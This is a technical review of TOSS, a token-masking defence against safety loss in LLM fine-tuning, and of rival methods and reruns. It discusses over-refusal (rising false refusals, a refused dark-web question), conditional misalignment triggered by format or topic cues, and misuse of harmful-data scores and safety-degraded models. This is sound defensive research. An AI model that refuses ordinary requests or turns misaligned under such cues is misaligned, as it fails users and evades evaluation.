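Refining the utility model left all three win rates slightly below those of plain TOSS. In each round, Li and colleagues collected 5,000 examples for further utility training, starting from the lowest-scoring tokens. Their explanation is that 3 percent of OpenOrca already represents the task well enough. The selection rule may also explain the result, because the utility model already predicts the lowest-scoring tokens far better than the safety-degraded model does and has little left to learn from them.

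### Whole examples admitted on one token

TOSS masks individual tokens, but TOSS-Pro adds whole answers to the harmful set, and one high-scoring token is enough to admit an answer. Suppose one token in a long history lesson scores 2.4 and the rest score near zero, while a harmful answer contains 200 tokens that each score 1.5. The lesson enters the harmful set first. Further training then makes the safety-degraded model better at predicting ordinary sentences about history, which raises their scores, so the next mask covers more of them. More history lessons may then qualify in a later round.

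In the random control, most of the selected examples would have been harmless, because the custom dataset is mostly ordinary text. Safety barely changed with these examples, but the SlimOrca win rate fell by more than five points. This would be expected if the safety-degraded model learned to predict useful text and the mask then removed that text. When examples were selected by score, usefulness held up, so most of them were presumably harmful.

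That is reassuring for a dataset with many harmful examples near the top of the ranking, but on a harmless dataset TOSS-Pro would still add k ordinary examples in every round, because the rule has no minimum score. Li and colleagues ran an experiment on data without openly harmful examples, but they used plain TOSS rather than TOSS-Pro. A minimum score would at least allow the refinement to stop when there are no harmful examples to find.

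Repeated refinement can also widen the gaps between subjects. This happened with the *Token Cleaning* variant that updates its reference model in rounds, though it aims to improve task quality, not safety. Over four versions of the reference model, a 3B Llama model gained more than five points on a truthfulness test and six on multilingual question answering, but lost about one point on a broad knowledge test. *Token Cleaning* attributes this to a rich-get-richer effect, in which the first reference model selects good tokens and improves in subjects it already handles well, while its mistakes in weaker subjects become training data.

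The same could happen with kinds of harm. A category that the starting model detects poorly would have few high-scoring tokens, contribute few examples and fall further behind the others. Separate win rates for the 11 HEx-PHI categories could show this, but an overall win rate can't.

### Other models to compare with

TOSS compares a harmful specialist with a task specialist. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, keep the harmful specialist but compare it with the original safety-trained model. Their method, DR-SFT, also replaces the yes-or-no mask with a weight for each token. When one of its constants, β, is small, the weight is approximately

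$$w\approx\min\left(1,\ \frac{2P_0}{P_0+P_h}\right)$$

where P_0 is the token's probability under the safety-trained model and P_h its probability under the safety-degraded one. A token that both models find equally probable gets full weight. If P_0 is 0.04 and P_h is 0.20, the weight is 0.33.

This removes the need to guess a discard ratio, and training on a dataset with no suspicious tokens would be almost normal. But the comparison uses only the safety part of the TOSS score. In the earlier example, "Step" had a TOSS score of zero because both kinds of training raised its probability from 0.05 to 0.20, but DR-SFT would cut its weight to 0.4. The method also still requires training a harmful model.

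PACT, by Wang and colleagues, compares the safety-trained model with the pre-trained model it came from. Both versions are public for many open models, so a developer doesn't need to build a dangerous one. But the contrast is less specific to safety, because the two versions differ in everything that chat training changes, including format, tone and willingness to follow instructions, and the pre-trained model wasn't trained specifically to be harmful. Replacing the safety-degraded model in TOSS with a pre-trained model would also undo the cancellation that comes from starting both reference models at the same point.

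Another option is to use several harmful models. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, average the losses of models trained on different kinds of bad advice, so that no single subject dominates. Suppose training on bad medical advice raises the log-probability of a medical term by 1.5, while training on bad legal or security advice leaves it unchanged. The average rise is 0.5, so the term now ranks below a falsely reassuring phrase that rises by 1.0 in all three models. The drawback is that the signal from a real harm confined to one subject also shrinks to a third. Kaczér and colleagues use the average to choose safe examples to add, not tokens to mask, so their work doesn't show how it would affect TOSS.

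### The cost of two reference models

TOSS needs a lot of memory and time to prepare data. Wu and colleagues measured what three methods needed to process about 14,000 Dolly examples before fine-tuning Gemma 2 27B. TOSS took 675 minutes and a peak of 242 gigabytes of memory, SEAL took 835 minutes and 291 gigabytes, and their own method, which masks segments of text, took 118 minutes and 58 gigabytes. Much of that saving probably comes from model size, since their method runs on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and not on the 27-billion-parameter model.

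TOSS-Pro takes even more compute, because two rounds require three scoring passes with the safety-degraded model instead of one, plus the additional training. The utility model doesn't change, so its losses need to be computed only once.

Li and colleagues argue that the extra computing is worthwhile. They compared TOSS with two defences that need less computing and act after standard fine-tuning. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity without any training, and Circuit Breakers adds a second stage of adapter training. On HEx-PHI, TOSS had a win rate of 87.54, compared with 50.34 for SafetyLock and 44.00 for Circuit Breakers. When the data contains fewer harmful examples, there is less damage to prevent, so the extra computing is harder to justify.

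### Keeping a deliberately unsafe model

Someone could steal the safety-degraded model by copying a small file. For Llama-3-8B, an adapter of the published size has about 7 million weights and takes up about 14 megabytes, and anyone with the public model can load it. For an open model this adds little danger, because attackers can already remove the safety training cheaply, as Qi and colleagues showed. The risk is greater for a company that keeps its weights secret. Its safety-degraded copy could be one of the few versions of the model that readily comply with harmful requests, and outsiders would have no easy way to make their own.

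Scoring requires only the probabilities of existing tokens, so the safety-degraded model never has to produce any text. A company can run it in a program that cannot generate text, restrict access to the weights, and delete them once the mask is finished. But a company that fine-tunes models for many customers would want to keep the weights, so that it could train the reference models once and use them on every new dataset.

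TOSS-Pro makes such reuse awkward because its safety-degraded model has trained on examples from a customer's dataset and may have memorized parts of them. A company that reused the refined model for the next customer could be retaining the first customer's data and letting it influence the next customer's mask. Restarting from the initial harmful set for each customer avoids this but loses part of the saving.

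The scores also need protection, because someone could train a model on the highest-scoring text to make it less safe. He and colleagues tested their own ranking this way. Kaczér and colleagues warn that methods for comparing aligned and misaligned models could help someone search for the most damaging training signals. They favor publishing code and overall results, but note that harmful training data and details useful to attackers may need additional safeguards.

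## June and July 2026: results from other research groups

Li and colleagues developed TOSS and ran its first tests. In June and July 2026, two other groups reran it as a baseline for their own methods, so both had an interest in outperforming it. A third group used the loss gap in reverse, to choose good examples to add to a dataset.

### A rerun on partly harmful data

In *Two to Tango*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested TOSS on the original paper's mixture of ordinary and potentially harmful examples. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with three random seeds. Every selection method kept 90 percent of the response tokens, which matches TOSS's usual discard ratio of 0.1. The table compares their win rates for Llama-3-8B with those in the original paper. "Random" means keeping randomly chosen whole examples.

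| Test | TOSS, original paper | TOSS, rerun | Random, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic test (safety) | 88.82 | 78.84 | 55.68 |
| HEx-PHI (safety) | 87.54 | 85.36 | 57.49 |
| SlimOrca (usefulness) | 68.37 | 62.72 | 50.38 |

The HEx-PHI results agree well. The other two are lower in the rerun, by 10 and almost 6 points, but still far above random selection. The rerun used GPT-5.3 Chat as the judge instead of GPT-4o, which could explain some of the difference. When Chen and colleagues had two other models judge the same answers, the safety ranking of the methods hardly changed (rank correlations of at least 0.93), so changing the judge probably affects the size of the win rates more than their order.

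TOSS also worked on the two model families it had not been tested on before. Qwen3-4B scored almost the same as Llama on all three tests, and Gemma-3-1B scored clearly lower than Llama only on HEx-PHI, at 76.18.

The paper reports a spread of 0.15 to 0.32 points between TOSS's three runs on HEx-PHI. With 330 prompts, changing one verdict from a win to a loss moves the win rate by 0.3 points, so the three separately trained models must have received almost identical verdicts, which is surprising. The spread also leaves out the uncertainty from having so few prompts, which is much larger.

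Chen and colleagues also measured attack success rates and false refusals, the share of harmless requests that a model declines as unsafe. The table gives both percentages for Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on the mixture and on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Method | Attack success, mixture | False refusals, mixture | Attack success, GSM8K | False refusals, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 52.8 | 4.7 | 38.4 | 4.3 |
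| Random | 49.6 | 5.1 | 36.9 | 4.6 |
| SEAL | 39.1 | 6.8 | 28.6 | 6.3 |
| LARF | 35.6 | 6.2 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| SQSD | 20.6 | 7.7 | 20.0 | 6.8 |
| TOSS | 21.9 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 9.2 |
| DualSelect | 15.8 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 5.1 |

TOSS cut attack success by more than half on both datasets. It also more than doubled false refusals and had the most of any method compared, so part of its safety gain may come from the model refusing more often in general. One possible cause is that some answers in the harmful part of the mixture are refusals. If TOSS masks words of compliance and keeps words of refusal, refusals make up more of the remaining training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because false refusals also doubled on GSM8K, which contains no refusals.

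One of the paper's examples shows that safety can be hard to distinguish from over-caution. When asked where to find the dark web, the TOSS model begins "I want to explore it", as if it were the user, and then refuses. The DualSelect model refuses more fluently and offers advice on online safety. Chen and colleagues count the refusal as good behaviour, although ordinary reference works contain the same information.

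The GSM8K results matter because the dataset contains nothing harmful. Llama's accuracy on its mathematics problems was 80.2 percent with TOSS and 79.7 percent with standard fine-tuning, so the mask did not appear to reduce accuracy. However, an attack success rate of 38.4 percent is very high after training on school mathematics. Wu and colleagues found rates between 1.7 and 11.4 percent on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning four other models on a different mathematics dataset, with a random fifth of the examples removed. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues count partly usable harmful answers as successes, which explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

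### Why DualSelect did better

Chen and colleagues' method, DualSelect, starts from a pool of safe answers to risky prompts. Before each pass through the data, it picks the tenth of this pool that the model predicts worst and whose gradients most oppose those of the task data. During training, it drops whole task examples that conflict with the chosen safe answers and adds a fraction of the safe answers' gradient to every weight update. TOSS only leaves tokens out and does not train the model on safe answers.

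This difference accounts for almost all of DualSelect's lead. Averaged over the two safety tests, the win rate for Llama was 87.98 with DualSelect and 82.10 with TOSS. When Chen and colleagues switched off the added gradient, DualSelect's win rate fell to 82.36. The two methods were therefore about equally good at choosing what to train on. A developer could also add safe answers to TOSS, but Chen and colleagues did not test that combination.

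DualSelect's lead over TOSS also depends on the test. On the Anthropic test, DualSelect beat TOSS by 12 points for Llama. That test's prompts come from the same Anthropic dataset on helpful and harmless behaviour as DualSelect's safe answers, though no prompt appears in both. On HEx-PHI, which has a different source, TOSS was ahead by half a point for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen, effectively a tie.

SQSD filters whole examples by measuring whether each example's gradient points toward dangerous or safe behaviour. For Llama, its average safety win rate was 82.18, almost the same as TOSS's, and it had fewer false refusals and a usefulness score one point higher. SEAL and LARF did much worse than TOSS, as one would expect if single tokens were the right unit. But SQSD's result suggests that the quality of the score matters at least as much as whether it is applied to tokens or whole examples.

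### A rerun on Alpaca and Dolly

Wu and colleagues published their rerun in July. They first removed any examples related to safety from Alpaca and Dolly, leaving no openly harmful answers for a filter to detect. They then compared TOSS with their own method, DataShield (a different 2026 paper uses the same name).

DataShield scores text using hidden states instead of losses. It shows three safety-trained models 100 harmful requests, each paired once with a refusal and once with a harmful answer. In each model, it finds the 16 main directions of the hidden states for the refusals and another 16 for the harmful answers. The score of a new piece of text is the share of its hidden state that lies along the harmful directions minus the share along the refusal directions, so shares of 50 and 30 percent give a score of 0.2. DataShield averages this score over the three models and can then drop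 whole examples or mask short stretches of text. For masking, it scores how much each stretch adds to the risk of the text before it.

DataShield's masks are no easier to interpret than those of TOSS. In one example, the task is to extract the names of an investment firm's partners from a passage, and DataShield masks several of the surnames.

Wu and colleagues tested TOSS in two ways. In one, they built the reference models from the model they were going to fine-tune, which is the intended way to use TOSS. In the other, they reused a mask made with a different model. Every method in the comparison removed or masked 20 percent of the data, twice the usual share for TOSS. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning on Dolly.

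| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Random masking | TOSS, own mask | TOSS, carried-over mask | DataShield masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 38.8 | 20.1 | 40.2 | 6.5 |
| Phi-3-medium | 64.5 | 61.2 | 19.5 | 42.1 | 12.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.1 | 47.3 | 22.1 | 45.8 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.2 | 29.7 | 19.6 | 36.2 | 6.4 |

With its own mask, TOSS brought all four models to about 20 percent, from an average of 46. Random masking left the average at 44, so training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the drop. This result strongly supports the score because it comes from competitors and from data with no obvious harm in them. On HarmBench, the reduction for Gemma 3 was smaller, from 38.4 to 32.5 percent, compared with 36.8 percent under random masking. The comparison in which each method used its own mask has no usefulness scores, so the effect on usefulness of masking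 a fifth of the tokens is unknown.

However, whole-example filters did as well as TOSS when they too used the target model. Averaged over both safety tests and all four models, the attack success rate was 25.4 percent with TOSS, 24.1 percent with He and colleagues' gradient ranking, 21.9 percent with LARF, and 20.4 percent with SOT, a recent method that weights examples by their similarity to safe and harmful collections. Only SEAL did worse than TOSS, at 28.0 percent. DataShield's masks averaged 15.6 percent.

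LARF therefore beat TOSS slightly in this rerun and lost to it by a wide margin in the one by Chen and colleagues. Harmful examples can't explain the disagreement, since TOSS was also well ahead of LARF on GSM8K. The two groups used different discard ratios, models and datasets, and nobody has repeated either comparison with the other group's settings. Until someone does, it is hard to claim that masking tokens is generally safer than dropping examples.

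### Masks made with another model

A token mask is specific to one tokenizer, so applying it directly to a model with a different tokenizer would mask the wrong words.

Wu and colleagues therefore converted each masked token into a range of characters in the original text, then masked every target-model token that overlapped that range. If the first model masked "malware" as one token and the target model splits the word, the target model masks both "mal" and "ware". If the first model masked only "mal" and the target model has a single token for the word, it has to mask the whole word, so the masked text can grow but not shrink.

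The carried-over masks often made results worse. On Alpaca, the HEx-PHI attack success rate for Qwen3-4B was 38.2 percent, compared with 32.1 for standard fine-tuning and 35.5 for random masking. For Gemma 3 it was 33.6, compared with 24.2 and 28.1. The masks made almost no difference to Gemma 2. They did help Phi-3-medium, where the rate fell from 62.0 to 39.5, compared with 58.2 for random masking. Usefulness was 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than with random masking for every model on both datasets. The pattern was the same when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the judge for Phi-3 and Qwen3.

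The researchers suggest that the weak transfer "may stem from" the tokenizers, but another of their experiments is evidence against this being the main cause. They made TOSS masks with Qwen2.5-7B and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, which splits ordinary text in essentially the same way. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI was still 42.6 percent, worse than with standard fine-tuning on either dataset. Masks made with Mistral-7B, which has a different tokenizer, gave 45.3 percent, so the tokenizer seems to matter only a little.

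A more likely cause is that models disagree about which data are risky. Wu and colleagues had different models score whole examples and compared the riskiest fifth chosen by each. On Dolly, the number of examples both models in a pair chose, divided by the number either chose, averaged 0.42. A typical pair therefore shared about 59 percent of their choices, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. The correlation between full rankings was only 0.22 on Dolly and 0.08 on Alpaca. The models also chose different kinds of task, with Mistral choosing more information extraction, for instance, and Gemma 2 more summaries.

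Such disagreement probably affects scores for single tokens more than scores for whole examples, which summarize a longer text. Consistent with this, when the scores came from another model, the average attack success rate on HEx-PHI after training on Dolly rose from 17.2 to 22.5 percent for LARF and from 20.3 to 41.1 percent for TOSS. The comparison is imprecise because chance variation is evidently large. For Gemma 3, SEAL and the gradient ranking both did about 7 points better with another model's scores than with Gemma 3's own, which is hard to explain except by chance.

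In DataShield's headline results, its masks had an average attack success rate on Dolly 29 points lower than TOSS's when TOSS used a carried-over mask, but only 10 points lower when TOSS used its own. About two thirds of the lead came from using TOSS in a way its developers did not propose. The remaining 10 points are still substantial, and transfer matters to a company that wants to clean a dataset once and use it for many models. But the smaller figure is more relevant to a developer fine-tuning only one model.

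### What it costs to make a new mask

Masks transfer poorly, so a developer needs new reference models for each base model. For Gemma 2 27B, Wu and colleagues measured 133 minutes and 65 gigabytes for LARF, compared with 675 minutes and 242 gigabytes for TOSS.

Chen and colleagues found a lower overhead for Llama-3-8B on the mixture of 112,000 examples. Training the two reference models and scoring the tokens took 0.82 times as much computing time as standard fine-tuning, compared with 1.15 times for SEAL's selection step, 0.96 for SQSD, 0.44 for DualSelect and 0.15 for LARF. Peak memory per GPU rose only from 39.8 to 40.2 gigabytes because the reference models are small adapters on a shared base.

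They put the total for TOSS at 1.72, assuming that fine-tuning on 90 percent of the tokens takes 90 percent of the time. That is reasonable for a method that drops whole examples, but with TOSS the model still has to process the masked tokens as context, so the real total is probably closer to 1.82.

A developer who reuses the reference models on another dataset for a similar task only has to run the two scoring passes. Reuse would save the most on small datasets like Dolly, where training the reference models is likely to take a large part of the total compute.

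### Turning the gap round

Kaczér and colleagues use a loss gap to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad data. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data is a known remedy. They asked whether a score could find ordinary examples that work better than random ones. For an instruction and answer d, the score is

$$s_d=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

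L is the average per-token loss over the whole answer. The bar means the first loss is also averaged over several misaligned models. The subtraction is the reverse of the one in TOSS, so an answer scores high when the aligned model predicts it much better than the misaligned models do. The high-scoring answers go into the training data.

The misaligned models are never trained on the dataset being tested. For a run on medical advice, the three scoring models are trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice. This imitates the situation of a company that doesn't know in advance what kind of bad data a customer will upload.

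Dividing by the aligned model's loss makes the gap relative, which can inflate the scores of short answers. Suppose a one-word answer has a loss of 0.02 under the aligned model and 0.10 under the misaligned ones, while a long answer has losses of 1.0 and 1.5. Without ε in the denominator, the short answer scores 4.0 and the long one 0.5, although the short answer's gap is only 0.08. With ε = 0.5, a value chosen only for this example, the scores become 0.15 and 0.33, and the long answer ranks first. TOSS uses the plain difference, so it doesn't need ε.

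Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 5,400 bad examples at a time and added 5 percent more examples from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset. They asked the fine-tuned models 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training subject. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged coherent but misaligned.

| Model and bad data | Nothing added | Random examples | Chosen by gap | Chosen by gap, refusals removed |
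|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.01 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 7B, legal | 25.29 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 0.79 |
| 7B, medical | 19.75 | 4.42 | 3.38 | 1.48 |
| 7B, security | 26.25 | 1.38 | 2.85 | 1.26 |
| 32B, code | 4.18 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 32B, legal | 40.83 | 3.21 | 13.77 | 4.01 |
| 32B, medical | 35.42 | 11.33 | 16.74 | 7.89 |
| 32B, security | 40.83 | 5.26 | 14.36 | 5.68 |

For the 7B model, the plain gap did worse than random choice on security advice and very slightly worse on legal advice. For the 32B model, it did much worse than random choice on three of the four datasets. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, because aligned and misaligned models differ sharply in how they treat harmful requests. The researchers noticed that these refusals led to more incoherent answers to general questions, so they removed every answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first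 ten words.

This also reduced misalignment in seven of the eight rows, which suggests that refusals were a poor choice for preventing misalignment too. The experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps a model trained on many refusals learns when to refuse but little about how to answer an ordinary question decently.

Adding random examples lowered the average misalignment rate from 18.8 to 2.2 percent for the 7B model and from 30.3 to 5.2 percent for the 32B model. Choosing examples by loss gap and removing refusals lowered it further, to 1.0 and 4.5 percent. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that examples chosen this way are the best defence overall, because most of the benefit came from adding ordinary examples of any kind. Each result is from a single run, and for the 32B model, choosing by gap and removing refusals was still slightly worse than random choice on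 legal and security advice.

A simpler alternative, which needs no misaligned models, did nearly as well for the 32B model. Kaczér and colleagues took random prompts from the same dataset and used the original model to generate new answers. The average misalignment rate was 5.1 percent, and fewer answers were incoherent than with any of the other mixtures.

The experiment scores whole answers and serves another purpose, but it is still a warning for TOSS. A loss-gap ranking puts first the text on which two models differ most, which is not necessarily the text that changes a third model most during training. In this experiment, the most obvious difference was refusal, and it was a distraction.

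### What mixed-in examples can hide

A model that looks safe after training on mixed data may still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the bad part of the mixture. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat answers. On standard test questions, less than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data. When a system prompt asked for answers to the same questions as Python strings, a format similar to the training data, the rate rose to 25.0 percent. It was still 22.3 percent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

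The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary data lowered the rate of bad answers even when the cue was present. Adding it afterward also worked quite well. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples gave misaligned answers to only 0.41 percent of the questions with the coding prompt, though that was still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

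These results weaken the evidence for the reversed gap. A mixture with 10 percent ordinary data made GPT-4o look safe on standard questions, and Kaczér and colleagues judged their mixtures mainly by such questions. They asked each question in three formats but reported a single rate, which could hide a large difference between formats. Dubiński and colleagues did not test examples chosen by a loss gap, so those examples may still give broader protection than random ones.

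There is some reason to doubt it. After training with the filtered examples, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to 52 percent of medical questions, about as many as with no defence, but to only 1.5 percent of general questions. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a method that leaves the customer's narrow task intact. The result also shows that the model had learned to behave very differently depending on the subject. A direct test would be to phrase the general questions as a medical consultation and check whether the misaligned answers return.

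TOSS stops the model from learning some of the tokens in bad examples, rather than diluting those examples with good ones. This may leave less behaviour for a cue to bring back. But the model still trains on the rest of each bad example, with the masked tokens visible as context. Neither rerun tested TOSS with harmful requests written in the style of the fine-tuning data, although this would need only a new set of prompts.

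## Where the loss gap misleads

Li and colleagues treat a token's high loss gap as a sign that training on it would weaken the model's refusals. In experiments with TOSS itself, weak reference models and masks carried over from another model sometimes did more harm than good, and some of the measured safety may be over-refusal. Other failures follow from how the score works, and the evidence for most of them comes from related methods.

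### Source mistaken for danger

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues applied TOSS to the mixture of 90,000 ordinary and 22,000 potentially harmful examples that Shen and colleagues had used for SEAL. This experiment can't show whether the score detects harm or only where a text came from. The harmful examples in the custom dataset come from Anthropic's red-teaming data, as do those used to train the safety-degraded model. The ordinary examples come from SlimOrca, and the utility data comes from the related OpenOrca. Harm and source therefore coincide almost perfectly.

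The sources also differ in ways unrelated to harm. The red-teaming answers that Li and colleagues print are short and conversational ("That's actually quite difficult"), while one of their Orca answers uses numbered steps. A safety-degraded model that had learned only the conversational style would still give red-teaming text high scores. Masking that text would make the final model safer because it contains the harmful answers. Masking did remove a far larger share of tokens from harmful examples than from ordinary ones, but a detector of conversational style would produce the same pattern.

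A version with 45,000 mathematics examples and 11,000 red-teaming examples has the same weakness. On HEx-PHI, TOSS had a win rate of 93.18 with this version, compared with 53.04 for SEAL. TOSS's win rate with the main mixture was 87.54. Conversational answers should be even easier to tell apart from mathematics than from Orca text, so TOSS's higher win rate with the mathematics version fits either explanation.

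In one of two other relevant tests, Li and colleagues left privacy violations out of the harmful reference data. The test's privacy examples came from another source, the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset, and TOSS had a win rate of 90.80 on HEx-PHI. But HEx-PHI covers 11 kinds of harm, and the custom data apparently still included the red-teaming examples, so masking those alone could explain the result. Win rates for just the privacy requests would be more informative.

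The attack success rate in this test was still 53.0 percent, down from 87.6 percent with standard fine-tuning. That probably overstates the remaining danger, because Li and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. One TOSS refusal they print begins "Oh no, little one!" and contains no phrase such as "I cannot". A judge model's average harmfulness rating fell from 4.17 to 2.40 on the 1-to-5 scale, so the model was much safer than the one with standard fine-tuning but still not safe.

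The other experiment used data with no openly harmful answers: the SlimOrca examples, 400 "obedient agent" examples and some ordinary examples that He and colleagues had identified as damaging. On HEx-PHI, TOSS had a win rate of 55.75 and SEAL 55.57. On the Anthropic test, the figures were 57.55 and 51.82. TOSS lost most of its lead without the red-teaming text, which would be expected if the score mainly reflects which dataset a token came from. But the lead would also shrink if there was less damage to prevent. For example, if the judge splits ties evenly and the comparison model complies with 12 percent of harmful requests, a model that complies with none has a win rate of 56.

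The rerun by Wu and colleagues is better evidence that the score detects more than source. Alpaca and Dolly contain no red-teaming text, yet on Dolly, TOSS's own mask made the models much safer than a random mask did. Conversational style could still affect the score if chatty answers in Dolly damage safety more than formal ones, but then the style would be a real risk and masking it would be correct. The shared source probably inflated the original results by an unknown amount without fully explaining them.

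An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying source and harm independently. One model would write harmful and harmless answers, each in a conversational and a step-by-step style. To imitate the original design, the safety-degraded model would train only on conversational harmful answers and the utility model only on step-by-step harmless ones. The table shows the predictions of each explanation for new answers.

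| New answers | Score if it detects danger | Score if it detects style |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational, harmful | High | High |
| Conversational, harmless | Low | High |
| Step-by-step, harmful | High | Low |
| Step-by-step, harmless | Low | Low |

The researchers would then swap the styles of the two reference sets and score everything again. A ranking based on danger should hardly change, while a ranking based on style should reverse. Fine-tuning with each mask would show how much of the safety gain remains after the swap. A possible fix is to have one model write both reference sets in the same style.

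### Likelihood is not effect

The loss gap indicates how training on a token would change a model only to the extent that the gradient approximation holds. Two methods from May 2026 estimate that change more directly, but for whole examples rather than individual tokens.

*GradShield* measures how an example would shift the first word of a reply to a harmful request. Let z be the raw score that the original model gives a word in that position, and let u(x) be the optimiser's step for example x, so that training moves the weights by −ηu(x). The example's score is

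$$\text{harm}(x)=u(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\left(z_{\text{I}}-z_{\text{Sure}}\right)$$

A positive score means that training on x makes "Sure" more likely relative to "I". One harmful request was enough to compute useful scores.

The researchers tested GradShield on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 obedient-agent examples. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all of them gave an average attack success rate of 75 percent. Removing the examples that Llama Guard flagged lowered the rate to 53 percent, and OpenAI's moderation tool lowered it to 29 percent. GradShield lowered it to 1 percent, and the model's summaries were as good as without filtering. When the added examples were openly harmful instead, GradShield lowered the rate from 98 to 1 percent. However, the score covers only one choice between two words, so it could miss examples such as false medical reassurance, which can do harm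 without making "Sure" more likely.

SQSD does not depend on particular words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, first recorded how a model's weights move when it trains on harmful answers and when it trains with DPO to prefer safe ones. They then compared these directions with the change that one training step on an example would make:

$$\text{SQSD}(x)=\sum_m\frac{\Delta W_m(x)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(x)\rVert}\cdot\left(\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right)$$

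ΔW_m(x) is the change to the m-th weight matrix, and the two V̂ terms are the directions scaled to length one. A high score means the step points more toward the harmful model than toward the safe one.

To test whether the score orders all the data correctly, not just the extremes, they divided examples into five groups of 1,000 by score and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-8B on Dolly. The reward model in the last row rates how safe the text reads.

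| Score | Highest group | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| SQSD without scaling ΔW | 13.1 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 16.9 | 0.6 |
| LARF | 84.2 | 70.9 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| He and colleagues' gradient ranking | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| Reward model | 59.8 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.5 |

With SQSD, the rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 cases, which covered three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. With each rival method, this happened in at most one of six cases.

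The row without scaling matters most for TOSS. The unscaled score is approximately the loss gap between a harmful model and a safety-trained one over the whole answer, and it ordered the groups badly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to short answers, which get high scores even when they do little damage. Scoring single tokens removes the differences in length, but the tokens' gradients still differ in size. Suppose one token causes a step of size 5 that points only slightly toward danger (a cosine of 0.2), and another causes a step of size 1 that points almost straight at it (0.9). Multiplying size by cosine gives 1.0 and 0.9, so an unscaled score ranks the first token higher. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the optimiser evens out the size of the steps.

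The same step can also do different amounts of damage at different points in training. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights at first moved quickly in the harmful direction, but its safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, yet the rating dropped below 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore computed gradients at a point where safety was sensitive to small changes. With a less sensitive starting point, the attack success rate of the highest-scoring group was 38.4 percent instead of 71.3, so scoring from there identified less of the damaging data. TOSS compares only two finished models and doesn't adjust for this.

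These are good reasons to expect SQSD to do better than TOSS, but in the rerun by Chen and colleagues, the two methods made Llama about equally safe. Likelihood and effect do differ, but nobody has shown that this difference makes TOSS less safe in practice.

### Words that neither model expected

The score depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, not their size. If the safety-degraded model gives a token a probability of 0.002 and the utility model gives it 0.0001, the score is ln 20, or 3.0. The token therefore ranks above "lock" in the break-in instructions, which scored 2.30 with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02. The token could be a surname, a product code or a typing error, and at such low probabilities a large ratio may reflect little more than chance differences in training.

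Masud and Parvez saw this tendency toward rare words in scores that match the safety part of the TOSS score. The full score may have the same problem, but that is an inference. Its second fine-tuned model could cancel some of the noise or add more.

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) introduced a remedy for the same problem in text generation. The method chooses the next token by comparing a strong "expert" model with a weak "amateur", such as a large and a small version of GPT-2, and favors tokens that the expert finds much more probable. Without a limit it could pick an absurd word simply because the amateur found it even less likely. It therefore considers only the tokens v that satisfy

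$$P_{\text{expert}}(v)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\max_w P_{\text{expert}}(w)$$

The right-hand side is a fraction α of the probability of the expert's most probable token. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) notes that the user has to choose α.

TOSS could apply this cutoff to the safety-degraded model and mask only tokens that pass it. With α = 0.1, "lock" would always pass, because the cutoff can't exceed 0.1. The token with a probability of 0.002 would pass only if the most likely token had a probability of 0.02 or less, which would mean the model was very uncertain about the next token.

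A cutoff does more harm in data selection than in text generation. A text generator can pick another word, but a word in the training data will affect the model unless TOSS masks it. Unexpected words also produce large gradients. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so its magnitude is 0.998 when p is 0.002 and 0.80 when p is 0.20. The name of an unusual poison could escape the mask because even the safety-degraded model gave it a low probability.

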